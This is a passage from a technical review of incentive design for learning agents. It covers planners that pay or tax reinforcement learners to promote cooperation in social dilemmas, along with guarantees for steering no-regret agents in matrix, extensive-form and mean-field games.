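which points towards defection until the bonus exceeds 1. Raising *c* by one unit adds ηp(1 − p) to each agent's update, and each unit of θ adds 2p(1 − p) to welfare. Multiplying these and adding up over two agents gives the planner's slope:

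4η[p(1 − p)]².

At p = 0.25 this is about 0.14η. It is positive even when the bonus is too small to change the final outcome, so the planner keeps raising the bonus. The ordinary reinforcement learner in the previous section lowered the bonus because it observed only the payments.

The planner's slope does not contain *c*, so it does not identify 1 as the point where the bonus becomes large enough. Baumann and colleagues therefore cap each incentive at 3 and subtract a small cost that grows with the expected payments. With their settings, the benefit of a larger bonus is about 20 times its cost at p = 0.25. The benefit shrinks as agents cooperate more often, and above roughly 91% cooperation it is smaller than the cost, so the planner begins to cut the bonus.

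### Cooperation with the planner on and off

In the experiments, the planner is a small neural network that takes both agents' actions as input and outputs a reward or punishment for each. The agents start by cooperating with probability 0.25 and play 4,000 episodes. Baumann and colleagues then switch the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs, with welfare in brackets.

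| Game | No planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% (2.024) | 98.7% (5.975) | 0.48% (2.60) |
| Chicken | 3.7% (5.44) | 99.0% (5.995) | 53.8% (5.728) |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% (2.00) | 99.1% (5.964) | 99.6% (5.986) |

The agents keep cooperating in the Stag Hunt because neither gains by defecting alone. In the other two games a lone defector gains, so one or both agents return to defecting. The planner has less room to raise the combined payoff in Chicken, where one defector and one cooperator already earn a combined 5.5 out of a possible 6.

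During training, the planner also switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection once cooperation was common. A reward and a punishment of the same size change an agent's incentive equally, but the planner gives the reward only when the agent cooperates and imposes the punishment only when it defects. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* = 0.25, a reward of size *c* averages 0.25*c* per round and a punishment of that size averages 0.75*c*. At *p* = 0.99, the averages are 0.99*c* and 0.01*c*.

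As defection became rare, the amount the planner handed out per round fell towards zero. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation still depended on the threat, as the collapse to 0.48% shows. The small amounts late in training could therefore be misread as a sign that the agents no longer needed the planner.

### Redistribution and estimated gradients

Baumann and colleagues also tested a revenue-neutral planner, which can move reward between the agents but can't add or remove any. In another variant, the planner has to estimate its gradients from play. The table shows mutual cooperation, followed by the average incentive per round.

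| Game | Exact gradients | Exact, revenue-neutral | Estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 98.7%, 0.77 | 91.4%, 0.61 | 61.3%, 3.31 |
| Chicken | 99.0%, 0.41 | 98.9%, 0.31 | 52.2%, 2.65 |
| Stag Hunt | 99.1%, 0.45 | 69.2%, 0.19 | 96.0%, 4.89 |

The 69.2% for the Stag Hunt has a standard deviation of 45 points, which is consistent with seven successful runs and three failures. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in that game is making mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, but redistribution can't do either for both agents at once.

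That may explain why the planner struggled, but redistribution can in principle make cooperation the better choice in all three games. Suppose the planner takes *d* from a lone defector and gives it to the cooperator. Agent 1's expected transfer is then d(p₁ − p₂), which has slope *d* in p₁, the same as a bonus of size *d*. If *d* is just above 1, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The failures must therefore come from the way the planner learns.

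Using estimated gradients worsened the results much more. The planner then multiplies two noisy estimates, one of how its incentives affect learning and one of how learning affects welfare. It gave out several times as much in incentives and achieved less cooperation in every game. The results worsened least in the Stag Hunt, probably because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, so even imprecise incentives can lead agents to it.

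### More players and a larger game

Baumann later extended the experiments in a thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present and to defect when it was absent.

The Coin Game was harder. In this game, taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent, and if both agents take every coin they can reach, their average reward is zero. The planner could add or subtract up to 1 point per step and had access to the agents' exact value functions. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, total reward rose above zero, but the size of the increase varied widely between runs. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes and never produced consistent cooperation.

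In one run, one agent ended up well below zero. Baumann tentatively attributes this to the planner rewarding or punishing agents for picking up coins of any colour, which led one agent to collect more coins than the other. In the thesis, Baumann calls the results mixed and the training process brittle.

### MetaGrad: measuring the effect of an actual update

In 2022, Yang and colleagues published MetaGrad, a method designed for larger games. Baumann's planner forecasts the agents' next update before it happens. MetaGrad waits for the update and then measures what it did:

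1. The agents play an episode under the current incentives.
2. Each agent updates its parameters from θᵢ to θ̂ᵢ. The planner repeats this calculation on its own copy, keeping track of how the incentives entered it.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies, which Yang and colleagues call the validation trajectory.
4. The planner measures welfare J in the validation trajectory and traces it back to its own parameters by the chain rule:

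∇_φ J = Σᵢ (∇_φ θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ᵢ J − ∇_φ cost.

This is the meta-gradient. Its first factor is the effect of the incentives on agent *i*'s update, and its second is the effect of the updated policy on welfare. For the cooperation bonus, the planner's slope becomes 4η · p(1 − p) · p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the probability of cooperating after the update. With small steps, this is almost the same as Baumann's slope. The difference matters more when agents learn from noisy samples of play, because their actual update may differ from the forecast.

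The extra episode doesn't slow training down much, because the agents also use it for their next update. Yang and colleagues use a PPO-style update for the planner, which limits how much one batch of data can change the planner.

They also ran Baumann's method in an Escape Room with two agents. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became numerically unstable, so they ended those runs after 6,000 episodes. In the thesis, the method also had trouble outside matrix games.

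### Escape Room and Cleanup

In the Escape Room experiments, the planner can add between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward for each action. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the highest total reward is 28, or about 26 after subtracting the planner's incentives of slightly more than 1 for each agent at the lever. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, the highest total is 45, or about 40 after subtracting incentives.

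MetaGrad reached about 26 and 40. The planner's network assigns incentives to actions rather than to agents, so its output does not grow with the number of agents. In the two-agent game, the agent at the lever received an incentive of slightly more than 1 for most of training, while the incentives for the agent that left fell to zero.

A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs. That run used the random seed on which Yang and colleagues had tuned the planner's settings, so its success may be weak evidence that the method works.

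They also tested Cleanup on a 7-by-7 map with two agents. With MetaGrad, one agent received incentives to clean and the other collected the apples, which produced high welfare. With the ordinary planner, the agents cleaned occasionally but immediately competed for whatever apples grew.

### Taxes, and a short-lived success

The meta-gradient also works for taxes, since an agent's after-tax income changes smoothly with the tax rates. In Gather-Trade-Build, MetaGrad produced higher welfare, measured as equality times productivity, than either the ordinary planner or the US federal tax. It did not need the curriculum that Zheng and colleagues used to train the AI Economist. These results, like those from the replication of the AI Economist, come from four runs on a small map.

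MetaGrad set much higher rates than the US tax on the first 10 coins of income and lower rates on the next 29. Yang and colleagues suggest that this gave agents less reason to stay in the lowest bracket. Incomes were less equal than under the US tax, but agents traded and built more. The less skilled agents had higher incomes before and after redistribution, because they sold more materials to the skilled builders.

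When Yang and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes, as in the AI Economist's curriculum, MetaGrad still did better than the ordinary planner. It also beat the US tax in three of the four runs, but in the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly around episode 150,000.

One run with the curriculum shows how early success can mislead a planner. By episode 1,300, the planner had put high taxes on the skilled agents, and incomes after redistribution were almost equal. The agents had not yet responded by working less, so equality rose while productivity held up, and measured welfare reached its peak. Then the skilled agents learned that high earnings were no longer worth the work, and productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900.

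The planner later changed the taxes, and between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 productivity recovered with little change in equality. By episode 100,000 the tax schedule resembled the US one, but with much lower rates on incomes between 39 and 84 coins. The slump only used computing time in the simulation, but people in a real economy would have to live through it.

### Agents that pay one another

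Agents can also reward each other without a central planner, as in Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Yang and colleagues developed two years before MetaGrad. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network, the incentive function, that sets how much to reward each of the other agents for their actions. The agent trains this function to maximise its own return from the game after the recipients have updated their policies, minus a penalty for the rewards it gives.

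LIO is a form of opponent shaping in which agents influence each other by giving rewards. A LOLA agent can influence others only through its moves in the game, so it may have to play badly to teach them something, whereas a LIO agent can play well and reward others at the same time. A LIO agent also adjusts the rewards it gives after the recipients have learned from them, rather than relying on a forecast of that learning.

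Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory. In experiments on the version with memory, two LIO agents also came close to full cooperation. But when a LIO agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself.

That experiment used the payoffs from the LOLA experiments: −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. A payment just above 1 is enough to make the ordinary learner cooperate against a defector. The learner then nets slightly more than the −2 it would get from mutual defection, while the LIO agent nets about −1 and so keeps nearly all the gain. The total before payments is −3, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation, so a central planner with a welfare goal would have a reason to go beyond the point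 where the LIO agent stops and get both agents to cooperate.

Groups of LIO agents approached the best possible total in Escape Rooms with two and three agents. Ordinary learners and LOLA agents, both given an extra "give reward" action, did so only in some runs.

In Cleanup, the agent that harvested apples learned to reward the one that cleaned. To see which actions it rewarded, Yang and colleagues periodically replaced its partner with scripted agents. One cleaned successfully, and another fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. At several points in training, the harvester rewarded successful cleaning much more than misses. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and the incentive function no longer distinguished misses from successful cleaning. An incentive that works well with the current agents may therefore be wrong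 for behaviour they no longer show. The problem did not arise in Escape Room, where agents kept exploring enough to test the incentives.

LIO needs agents whose owners choose to install it, while MetaGrad only needs agents that learn from a reward the planner can add to. MetaGrad therefore suits groups in which nobody has volunteered to reward the others.

### Planning without the agents' parameters

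MetaGrad and the main version of LIO both use the other agents' policy parameters. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes this requirement. Its planner has no information about the agents' networks or learning rules. It records states, actions and rewards, and uses them to estimate which actions are worth taking.

The planner uses these recordings to train three sets of value estimates, or Q-values, for each agent. One set predicts the agent's own future reward without incentives, another predicts it with the current incentives, and the third predicts the reward of the whole group. The planner uses offline Q-learning, which can estimate the value of good behaviour from recordings of agents that behaved less well.

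For each recorded situation, the planner finds the action that is best for the group, given what the other agents did, and the action that is best for the agent itself under the current incentives. If the two differ, it adjusts the incentives to reduce

loss = −log( e^Q(g) / Σₐ e^Q(a) ),

where *g* is the action that is best for the group and Q is the agent's own value with incentives. The loss falls as *g* becomes more attractive to the agent. Its meta-gradient passes through an update of the planner's own Q-values, where MetaGrad's passes through the agents' policies.

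In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperation bonus *c* and accurate Q-values, cooperating is worth c − 1 more to an agent than defecting, so the loss is log(1 + e^(1 − c)). The pressure to raise the bonus is e^(1 − c)/(1 + e^(1 − c)), which is about 0.73 with no bonus and 0.60 at c = 0.6. Once *c* exceeds 1, the agent's best action is also the group's best, and the adjustment stops. The pressure doesn't depend on how often the agents currently cooperate, as long as the recordings include enough cooperation to estimate its value.

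Guresti and colleagues found that IQ-Flow removed both greed and fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In Escape Room it reached the best totals before payments, 28 with five agents and 45 with ten. It was faster than MetaGrad with five agents. The researchers could not reproduce MetaGrad's published success with ten agents, where their implementation did about as badly as no planner. This casts some doubt on the published result, though a difference in implementation or tuning could also explain the failure to reproduce it.

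In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow did as well as the benchmark, in which agents share all their rewards, and MetaGrad came close. IQ-Flow gave incentives only to the cleaner, while MetaGrad also gave the harvester an incentive it did not need. But IQ-Flow was unstable late in training, when the agents' policies had drifted from the behaviour the incentives were designed for. Guresti and colleagues dealt with this by resetting the agents every 1,000 episodes, which is possible only in a simulation.

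They then froze a trained incentive function and gave it to new agents. These agents learned faster and ended with higher returns than agents with shared rewards. This is good evidence that the incentives themselves work, since they stayed fixed while the new agents learned.

### When the size of the rewards changes

An incentive that is just large enough to make agents cooperate can become too small when the payoffs change. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma doubles, an agent gives up 2 instead of 1 by cooperating, and a bonus of 1.1 no longer changes the outcome. The agents still face the same dilemma, because the order of the payoffs has not changed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) reports that LIO agents cooperated well under one set of payoffs and poorly after a simple rescaling.

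DRIVE, an alternative, does not train an incentive function. An agent whose latest step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The sender adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own reward. If there are several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference, so the most exploited neighbour determines a defector's penalty.

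Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector reports 4, the cooperator's average is 0, and the difference is −4. After the exchange, the defector has 0 and the cooperator has 4. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, so cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change this.

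The full swap requires repeated exploitation. If two agents have long cooperated and one defects once, the victim's average is still about 3. The difference is then −1, and the defector ends up with 3, the same as it would have received by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the penalty responds more to systematic exploitation than to one unlucky round.

The researchers tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE, an earlier method that exchanges fixed tokens, cooperated most in the Coin Game and Harvest. The researchers then made the rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump in steps or oscillate during training. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under the first three changes. When the rewards oscillated, its cooperation dipped each time they came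 close to zero, then recovered. LIO maintained cooperation only in the four-agent Coin Game, and MATE sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. Because it uses the lowest reported difference, a single neighbour that sends a false difference can impose a penalty on an agent that has done nothing wrong. If nobody takes part, the agents learn independently. The theory also assumes that agents are alike, so it does not establish how the exchange would treat an agent that earns more through skill.

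### How far ahead to look

Yang and colleagues calculate only one update ahead in MetaGrad. They reason that only the final incentives have to be right, so there is no obvious need to work out the agents' full response to every earlier version. The main evidence against this is the slump in Gather-Trade-Build, where high taxes looked good one update later but ruinous several thousand episodes later.

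A short horizon can also stop a planner from ever offering a bonus. With the settings of Baumann and colleagues, the slope formula increases the cooperation bonus only while the agents cooperate more than about 0.7% of the time. Below that, one update changes the agents' behaviour so little that the expected payments outweigh the benefit. Agents left alone for 4,000 episodes end up cooperating about 0.6% of the time. A planner introduced then, and able to pay only this bonus, would leave it at zero and never reach the threshold of 1.

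For LIO, Yang and colleagues propose holding the incentive fixed and differentiating through several of the recipients' updates. Balaguer and colleagues did something similar in the shared-pot game, differentiating through ten learning steps. Using more steps takes more computation and lets errors in the model of the agents build up further.

### What agents might hide

The planner's access to the agents is easy to arrange in a simulation but hard elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues propose estimating each agent's parameters by finding the values that make its observed actions most likely, but their experiments did not test this. A decentralised version of LIO that uses such estimates solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly than the version with full access.

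Even when the planner estimates the agents' parameters, it must still assume a learning rule to use them in. For the cooperation bonus, a wrong guess about the agents' step size makes the planner's slope too large or too small but doesn't change its sign. A wrong guess about the kind of learner can be worse, because an agent that looks further ahead than the planner assumes may defect to attract a larger bonus.

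Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have reasons to conceal how they work. They recommend that developers make agents' intentions as transparent as possible and give them simple ways to receive rewards and punishments. Competing developers may not want to do this.

IQ-Flow makes hidden policies much less of an obstacle, but its planner still needs each agent's reward. In the experiments, the simulator supplies it. Outside a simulator, the agent or its owner might have to report it, and an agent that exaggerated how much it loses by cleaning the river would receive a larger payment for cleaning. The planner would then have to get agents to report honestly, which is the problem classical mechanism design set out to solve.

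## Guarantees for steering learning agents with payments

The planners in the previous section need a model of how agents learn, and a wrong model can mislead them. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues assume only that each agent has no regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total reward that the best single action would have earned, given what the others did and what the planner offered, minus the total reward the agent earned. An agent has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than T. Under many standard learning algorithms, regret grows like √T, so after a million rounds it is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

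### The steering problem

The agents play the same game for T rounds. The planner knows the game's payoffs and a limit R(T) on each agent's regret. Before each round it promises each agent a payment that depends on what everybody does. Payments can't be negative, so the planner can reward agents but not fine them. It also has a target, which is a Nash equilibrium with one prescribed action for each agent. The planner solves the steering problem if, as T grows,

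- the average payment to each agent approaches zero,
- the share of rounds in which the agents play the target approaches 100%.

The condition on payments counts only the money the planner hands over. It can promise large sums for events that rarely happen.

Suppose both agents in the Stag Hunt habitually defect, and the planner promises 1.1 to any agent that cooperates while the other defects. If the other agent defects, cooperating now earns 1.1 instead of 0, and defecting earns 1. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 2. Cooperating is better either way, so a no-regret agent must learn to cooperate. Once both agents cooperate, the planner pays almost nothing.

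The agents' low regret also limits how much the planner pays. An agent gives up at least 0.1 each time it defects, so if its average regret is 0.001, it can defect in at most 1% of rounds. The other agent collects at most 1.1 in each of those rounds, so the average payment is at most 0.011 per round. Promising a larger payment can reduce what the planner actually pays. If the planner promises 2, an agent gives up at least 1 by defecting, so it can defect in at most 0.1% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.002.

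### A standing payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma

This approach fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there. If both agents cooperate in nearly every round, each has a regret of about 1 per round unless the planner pays it at least 1 for cooperating. The planner has to make this payment in the very situation it wants to make permanent, so two agents cost it at least 2 per round for as long as they cooperate. (A planner that may also punish can rely on threats, as in the experiments of Baumann and colleagues.)

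### The theorem for single-move games

Zhang and colleagues prove that vanishing payments are enough to reach any equilibrium with one prescribed action per agent, in any game where *n* agents each choose one action per round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the planner promises agent *i*

- nothing if it departs from its target action,
- α if everybody plays the target,
- 1 + α if it plays its target action and somebody else does not.

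When another agent deviates, the payment of 1 + α is more than agent *i* could gain by deviating too. When all the other agents play the target, agent *i* cannot gain by deviating because the target is an equilibrium, and α breaks any tie in favour of the target action. The target action is therefore always better by at least α.

The rest of the proof balances two costs. An agent loses at least α each time it deviates, so its regret limits it to deviating in a fraction R(T)/(αT) of rounds. The planner pays each agent α in normal rounds and up to 1 more when somebody else deviates, for an average of at most

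α + nR(T)/(αT).

A smaller α makes the normal rounds cheaper but allows more deviations. Zhang and colleagues set α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T. Both the average payment to each agent and the distance from the target are then at most

2√ε.

The distance adds up the differences between actual and target frequencies over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If regret grows like √T, the bound shrinks like T^(−1/4). For two agents with R(T) = √T, the bound is 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.057 after 100 million. The guarantee is better for the Stag Hunt because an agent already loses by deviating alone, so the planner can set α to zero.

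Although the average payment vanishes, the total keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough. In the Stag Hunt with a budget of 100, for example, two agents could defect in every round unless the planner promises a lone cooperator more than 1. When it does, one agent cooperates and collects the money, then both return to defecting. The budget runs out in fewer than 100 such rounds. Because the promised payments are capped, these rounds add only a limited amount to the agents' regret, so both still count as having no regret.

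A guarantee for all no-regret agents has to cover the ones that are hardest to steer, and real learners may be easier. In experiments by Baumann and colleagues, agents kept cooperating in the Stag Hunt after the planner stopped paying.

### Games with several moves

Poker is an extensive-form game, in which players make several moves and may not know everything that has happened. In such a game, the planner might see each agent's complete strategy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, or only the moves the agent made.

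A planner that sees complete strategies can protect each agent from the others' deviations. The planner pays each agent the difference between what the agent would have earned if all the others had followed the target and what it actually earned. The planner adds a small bonus for following the target and an amount that keeps the payment from becoming negative.

If the planner sees only the moves, any fixed cap on its promised payments is too low for some games, even when the agents have zero regret. An example is a Stag Hunt in which *n* agents move in turn. The planner has to reward an agent for cooperating among defectors without also rewarding it when everybody cooperates. The only situation that distinguishes these cases occurs in about 1/n² of plays, so a payment there has to be roughly proportional to *n* to change the agent's choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the promised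 payment grow with the number of rounds. Everybody receives a small payment α when all follow the target, and when somebody deviates, those who followed it receive a large payment P.

The table gives the rates when regret grows like √T.

| Game | What the planner sees | Cap on promises | Distance from target | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | Actions | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
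| Several moves | Complete strategies | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Several moves | Moves made | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) |

The planner may also want an equilibrium in which agents randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove that vanishing payments alone can't always steer agents to one, but that the planner succeeds if it can also give each agent private advice about what to do. If the planner gives advice and sees the agents' complete strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at the slower rate of T^(−1/6).

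In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm that keeps a table of regrets for every decision in a game such as poker. The values of α and P from the theory are extreme, so the researchers used a fixed P and adjusted α during play. In most of the games tested, a P of 8 or less brought the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds.

### Learning what the agents want

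All of these results except the one on computing the equilibrium during play start from a known target, and all require the planner to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know the payoffs in single-move games. The planner begins knowing only the agents and their possible actions.

Raising the payment for B until a learning agent switches from A may not show how much it prefers A to B, because the agent responds to its history as well as to current payments. Suppose a gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has drifted towards defection for 10,000 rounds. If the planner now offers a bonus of 2 for cooperating, the learner's slope changes from −1 to +1, but it takes about another 10,000 rounds to drift back to where it started. Over the whole period it has no regret, because always cooperating would have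 lost as much in the first half as it gained in the second.

In the 2025 algorithm, the planner also learns, with the opposite aim to the agent's. It starts by paying 1 for each action. After every round, it lowers the payments for the actions the agent favours and raises the others, keeping their sum fixed. The agent moves towards whatever earns it the most. On average, the payments approach the point where all actions earn the agent the same total, so actions it values less receive higher payments. If the agent values action A at 0.7 and action B at 0.3, the average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2, and the planner learns that the agent values A 0.4 more than B.

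With several agents, the planner works in stages:

1. It studies one agent at a time. It pays each of the others 2 for a recommended action, which is more than they could gain by refusing, and uses the method above on the agent it is studying. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions.
2. It computes the best outcome for the estimated payoffs.
3. It steers the agents there, paying slightly more than the estimates require in case they are wrong.

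The planner signals to each agent whether it is studying the agent or recommending an action. The proof requires each agent to have low regret under each signal separately, so that its experience under one signal can't delay its learning under another.

Learning all payoffs to within ε takes a number of rounds that is polynomial in M, the number of joint actions, and proportional to 1/ε². But M grows exponentially with the number of agents, n. If each agent has two actions, M is 1,024 for ten agents and over a million for twenty. Apart from logarithmic factors, any algorithm needs at least about nM rounds to learn the game.

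### The most a planner can gain

The planner can't choose a target before it knows the payoffs, so Zhang and colleagues have it maximize a utility function minus the payments it makes. Their benchmark is a *correlated equilibrium with payments*. The planner draws a joint recommendation at random, tells each agent only its own part, and promises payments that make following that part the agent's best choice. F* is the highest utility, minus payments, that the planner can get from any such arrangement.

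If the planner's utility is welfare, the planner does best in the Prisoner's Dilemma by paying each agent 1 for mutual cooperation. Welfare minus payments is then F* = 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 2 under mutual defection. The ongoing payment is therefore worthwhile, whereas the original steering problem rules it out.

Advice can sometimes replace payments. In a game of Chicken, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 2. To keep both agents cooperating, the planner must pay each of them 0.5, which leaves a total welfare of 5 after subtracting the payments. The planner could instead recommend mutual cooperation half the time and otherwise pick one agent at random to defect. An agent told to cooperate then knows that the other will cooperate with probability two thirds. Defecting would gain it 0.5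 with that probability and lose it 1 with probability one third, so it would gain nothing on average. Both agents can therefore follow the advice without payment, and total welfare averages 5.75, which is the value of F* in this game.

The algorithm achieves an average of at least F* minus a term that shrinks like T^(−1/4). Zhang and colleagues also prove that against some no-regret agents, no planner, even one that knows all the payoffs, can beat F* by more than a term that shrinks roughly like T^(−1/2). Other no-regret agents may be easier to exploit. In 2019, Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed that a leader that knows what type of learning algorithm an agent uses can sometimes earn more than it could from an agent that always responds optimally.

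### Private payoffs in games with several moves

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to extensive-form games. The planner knows the rules, the probabilities of any chance events and its own objective, but not the agents' payoffs, which are again private. It observes only how each play of the game went.

Their algorithm returns to the idea of raising a payment until the agent switches, but it gives the agent a new "context" for every test, a label under which the agent starts learning afresh. Suppose the planner wants to know how much less an action is worth than the agent's best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, it tries bonuses of 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each. If the agent mostly ignores the action at 0.25 and mostly takes it at 0.75, the planner can conclude that the gap lies between 0.17 and 0.83. This range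 is wider than 0.25 to 0.75 to allow for the agent's mistakes while it learns. The planner then repeats the test on the smaller range. Tests get longer as the range narrows, and once it is only 0.01 wide, each test takes 2.56 million rounds.

The algorithm has three parts, which run side by side:

- *Learn* uses about T^(3/4) of the rounds for these tests, or one million out of 100 million.
- *Compute* updates the planner's recommendations with two learning algorithms. One improves the planner's objective, and the other looks for profitable ways to disobey.
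- *Steer* uses the remaining rounds to give recommendations, with a small payment when everybody obeys and a large one to those who obey when somebody else does not.

Up to logarithmic factors, the frequency of disobedience and the shortfall from the best equilibrium both shrink like T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink like T^(−1/8). The 2023 paper left open whether a planner could find the best equilibrium while seeing only the agents' moves. Yorulmaz and Başar show that it can if the agents have no regret within each context. But their planner may have to test an enormous number of cases, because the list of cases covers every combination of complete strategies.

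Experiments with the method used CFR+ agents in a Stag Hunt and in Kuhn poker, a simplified two-player poker game. In the Stag Hunt, the agents began to follow recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took much longer to improve because the planner was still learning that mutual cooperation was best.

### Very large populations

Learning about every combination of actions is infeasible with thousands of agents. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses a mean-field game, in which agents are interchangeable and each one's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions. Mguni and colleagues used the same simplification to handle 2,000 agents. In Widmer, Huang and He's setting, the planner also has to learn how actions change agents' states and what the agents' own rewards are.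 After each round, it sees the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent.

The planner keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data. It picks the policy that would be best under the most favourable of these models, and pays agents to follow it. If the policy does as well as that model predicts, the planner has reached its goal. If not, the planner can tell from the agents' behaviour that the model was wrong. The payments compare how often agents choose each action in each state with how often the target policy would, so the planner can calculate them without knowing which states the actions lead to.

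Because the target changes, it is not enough to assume that agents have low ordinary regret. Ordinary regret compares an agent's record with one fixed policy for the whole run, but the planner may want one policy in the first half and another in the second. Widmer and colleagues therefore require low *adaptive regret*, which means low regret over every stretch of rounds. Their planner changes the target only when it has doubled its data on some state and action, so the number of changes grows only with the logarithm of T.

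If adaptive regret grows like √T and the agents' rewards are not too complicated to estimate, the total shortfall in the planner's utility grows like T^(3/4), so the average shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/4), as in the smaller games. The guarantee on payments is weaker. If agents have no rewards of their own, average payments approach zero. Otherwise, the planner tries to cancel their rewards by paying the difference between each reward and the maximum possible reward, and the theorem guarantees only that the average excess over these ongoing payments approaches zero.

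That standing payment can be wasteful. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, the target earns agents 0.5 and every alternative earns them 0.2. They would stay at the target without payment, but the baseline still pays them 0.5 per round. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

### Incentives as a control problem

In *Adaptive Incentive Design* (2021), the control engineers Lillian Ratliff and Tanner Fiez treated the planner as a controller that estimates agents' unknown preferences from their responses and adjusts incentives as its estimates improve. Such methods usually require *persistent excitation*, meaning that incentives must keep varying enough to reveal every unknown quantity. This variation conflicts with settling on the best incentive.

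Boyi Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to avoid recomputing the agents' equilibrium for every incentive. In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, the planner and the agents each take one step at a time, while the planner learns how its incentives affect the equilibrium. The method provably converges when the equilibrium is stable and changes smoothly with the incentive. The proof does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium switches suddenly at a bonus of 1.

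Two papers from 2026 reduce the need for constant variation. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, from April, each agent chooses a number *x*, such as how much electricity to use, to minimise a private cost plus *p* times *x*, where *p* is the planner's price. If the private cost is (x − 0.2)² and the planner wants the agent to choose 0.5, it must set a price of −0.6, which is a subsidy. A planner that wrongly believes the agent prefers 0.3 would set the subsidy at only 0.4, and the agent would choose *x* = 0.4.

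The planner alternates between two modes. When it has too little information, it sets random prices and updates its estimates. Otherwise it uses the price that its current estimates recommend. The planner's regret, which is the sum of squared distances from the desired choices, then grows no faster than t^(2/3) log t, so the average falls to zero at a rate of about t^(−1/3). In simulation, when the random prices varied too little, the average distance barely fell over the whole run. The theory assumes that agents respond at once with their exact best choice and don't affect one another.

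Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, allow agents to interact through a shared state, such as the pollution that several countries produce. The state changes linearly with the agents' actions, and costs are quadratic. Play proceeds in seasons:

1. The planner announces taxes and subsidies based on its current estimates, plus a random variation that shrinks over time.
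2. The agents play the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game.
3. The planner observes their behaviour with some noise and updates its estimates, correcting for the bias that the noise would cause.

With well-chosen settings, the average shortfall in social cost after H seasons shrinks roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)), where *n* is the number of variables in the state. The average net budget also approaches zero, but more slowly. This planner can collect taxes as well as pay subsidies, so it can support outcomes that would otherwise need ongoing payments.

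The bound on the shortfall shrinks much more slowly when the state has more variables. To halve the bound, the planner needs 8 times as many seasons if the state has one variable, and about two million times as many if it has ten.

### How well the assumptions fit deep learners

The strongest assumption in the control papers is that agents respond optimally straight away, which deep reinforcement learners don't do. In Gather-Trade-Build, for example, skilled agents needed thousands of episodes to learn that high taxes made extra work pointless.

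Having no regret is a weaker requirement, but neural networks aren't guaranteed to meet it either. The usual proofs cover algorithms that directly adjust the probability of every action in a small game, and they hold even if an adversary picks the rewards. A network trained with PPO may never try the sequence of actions that would earn it the planner's payment. In that case its regret stays large indefinitely, and the theorems don't apply.

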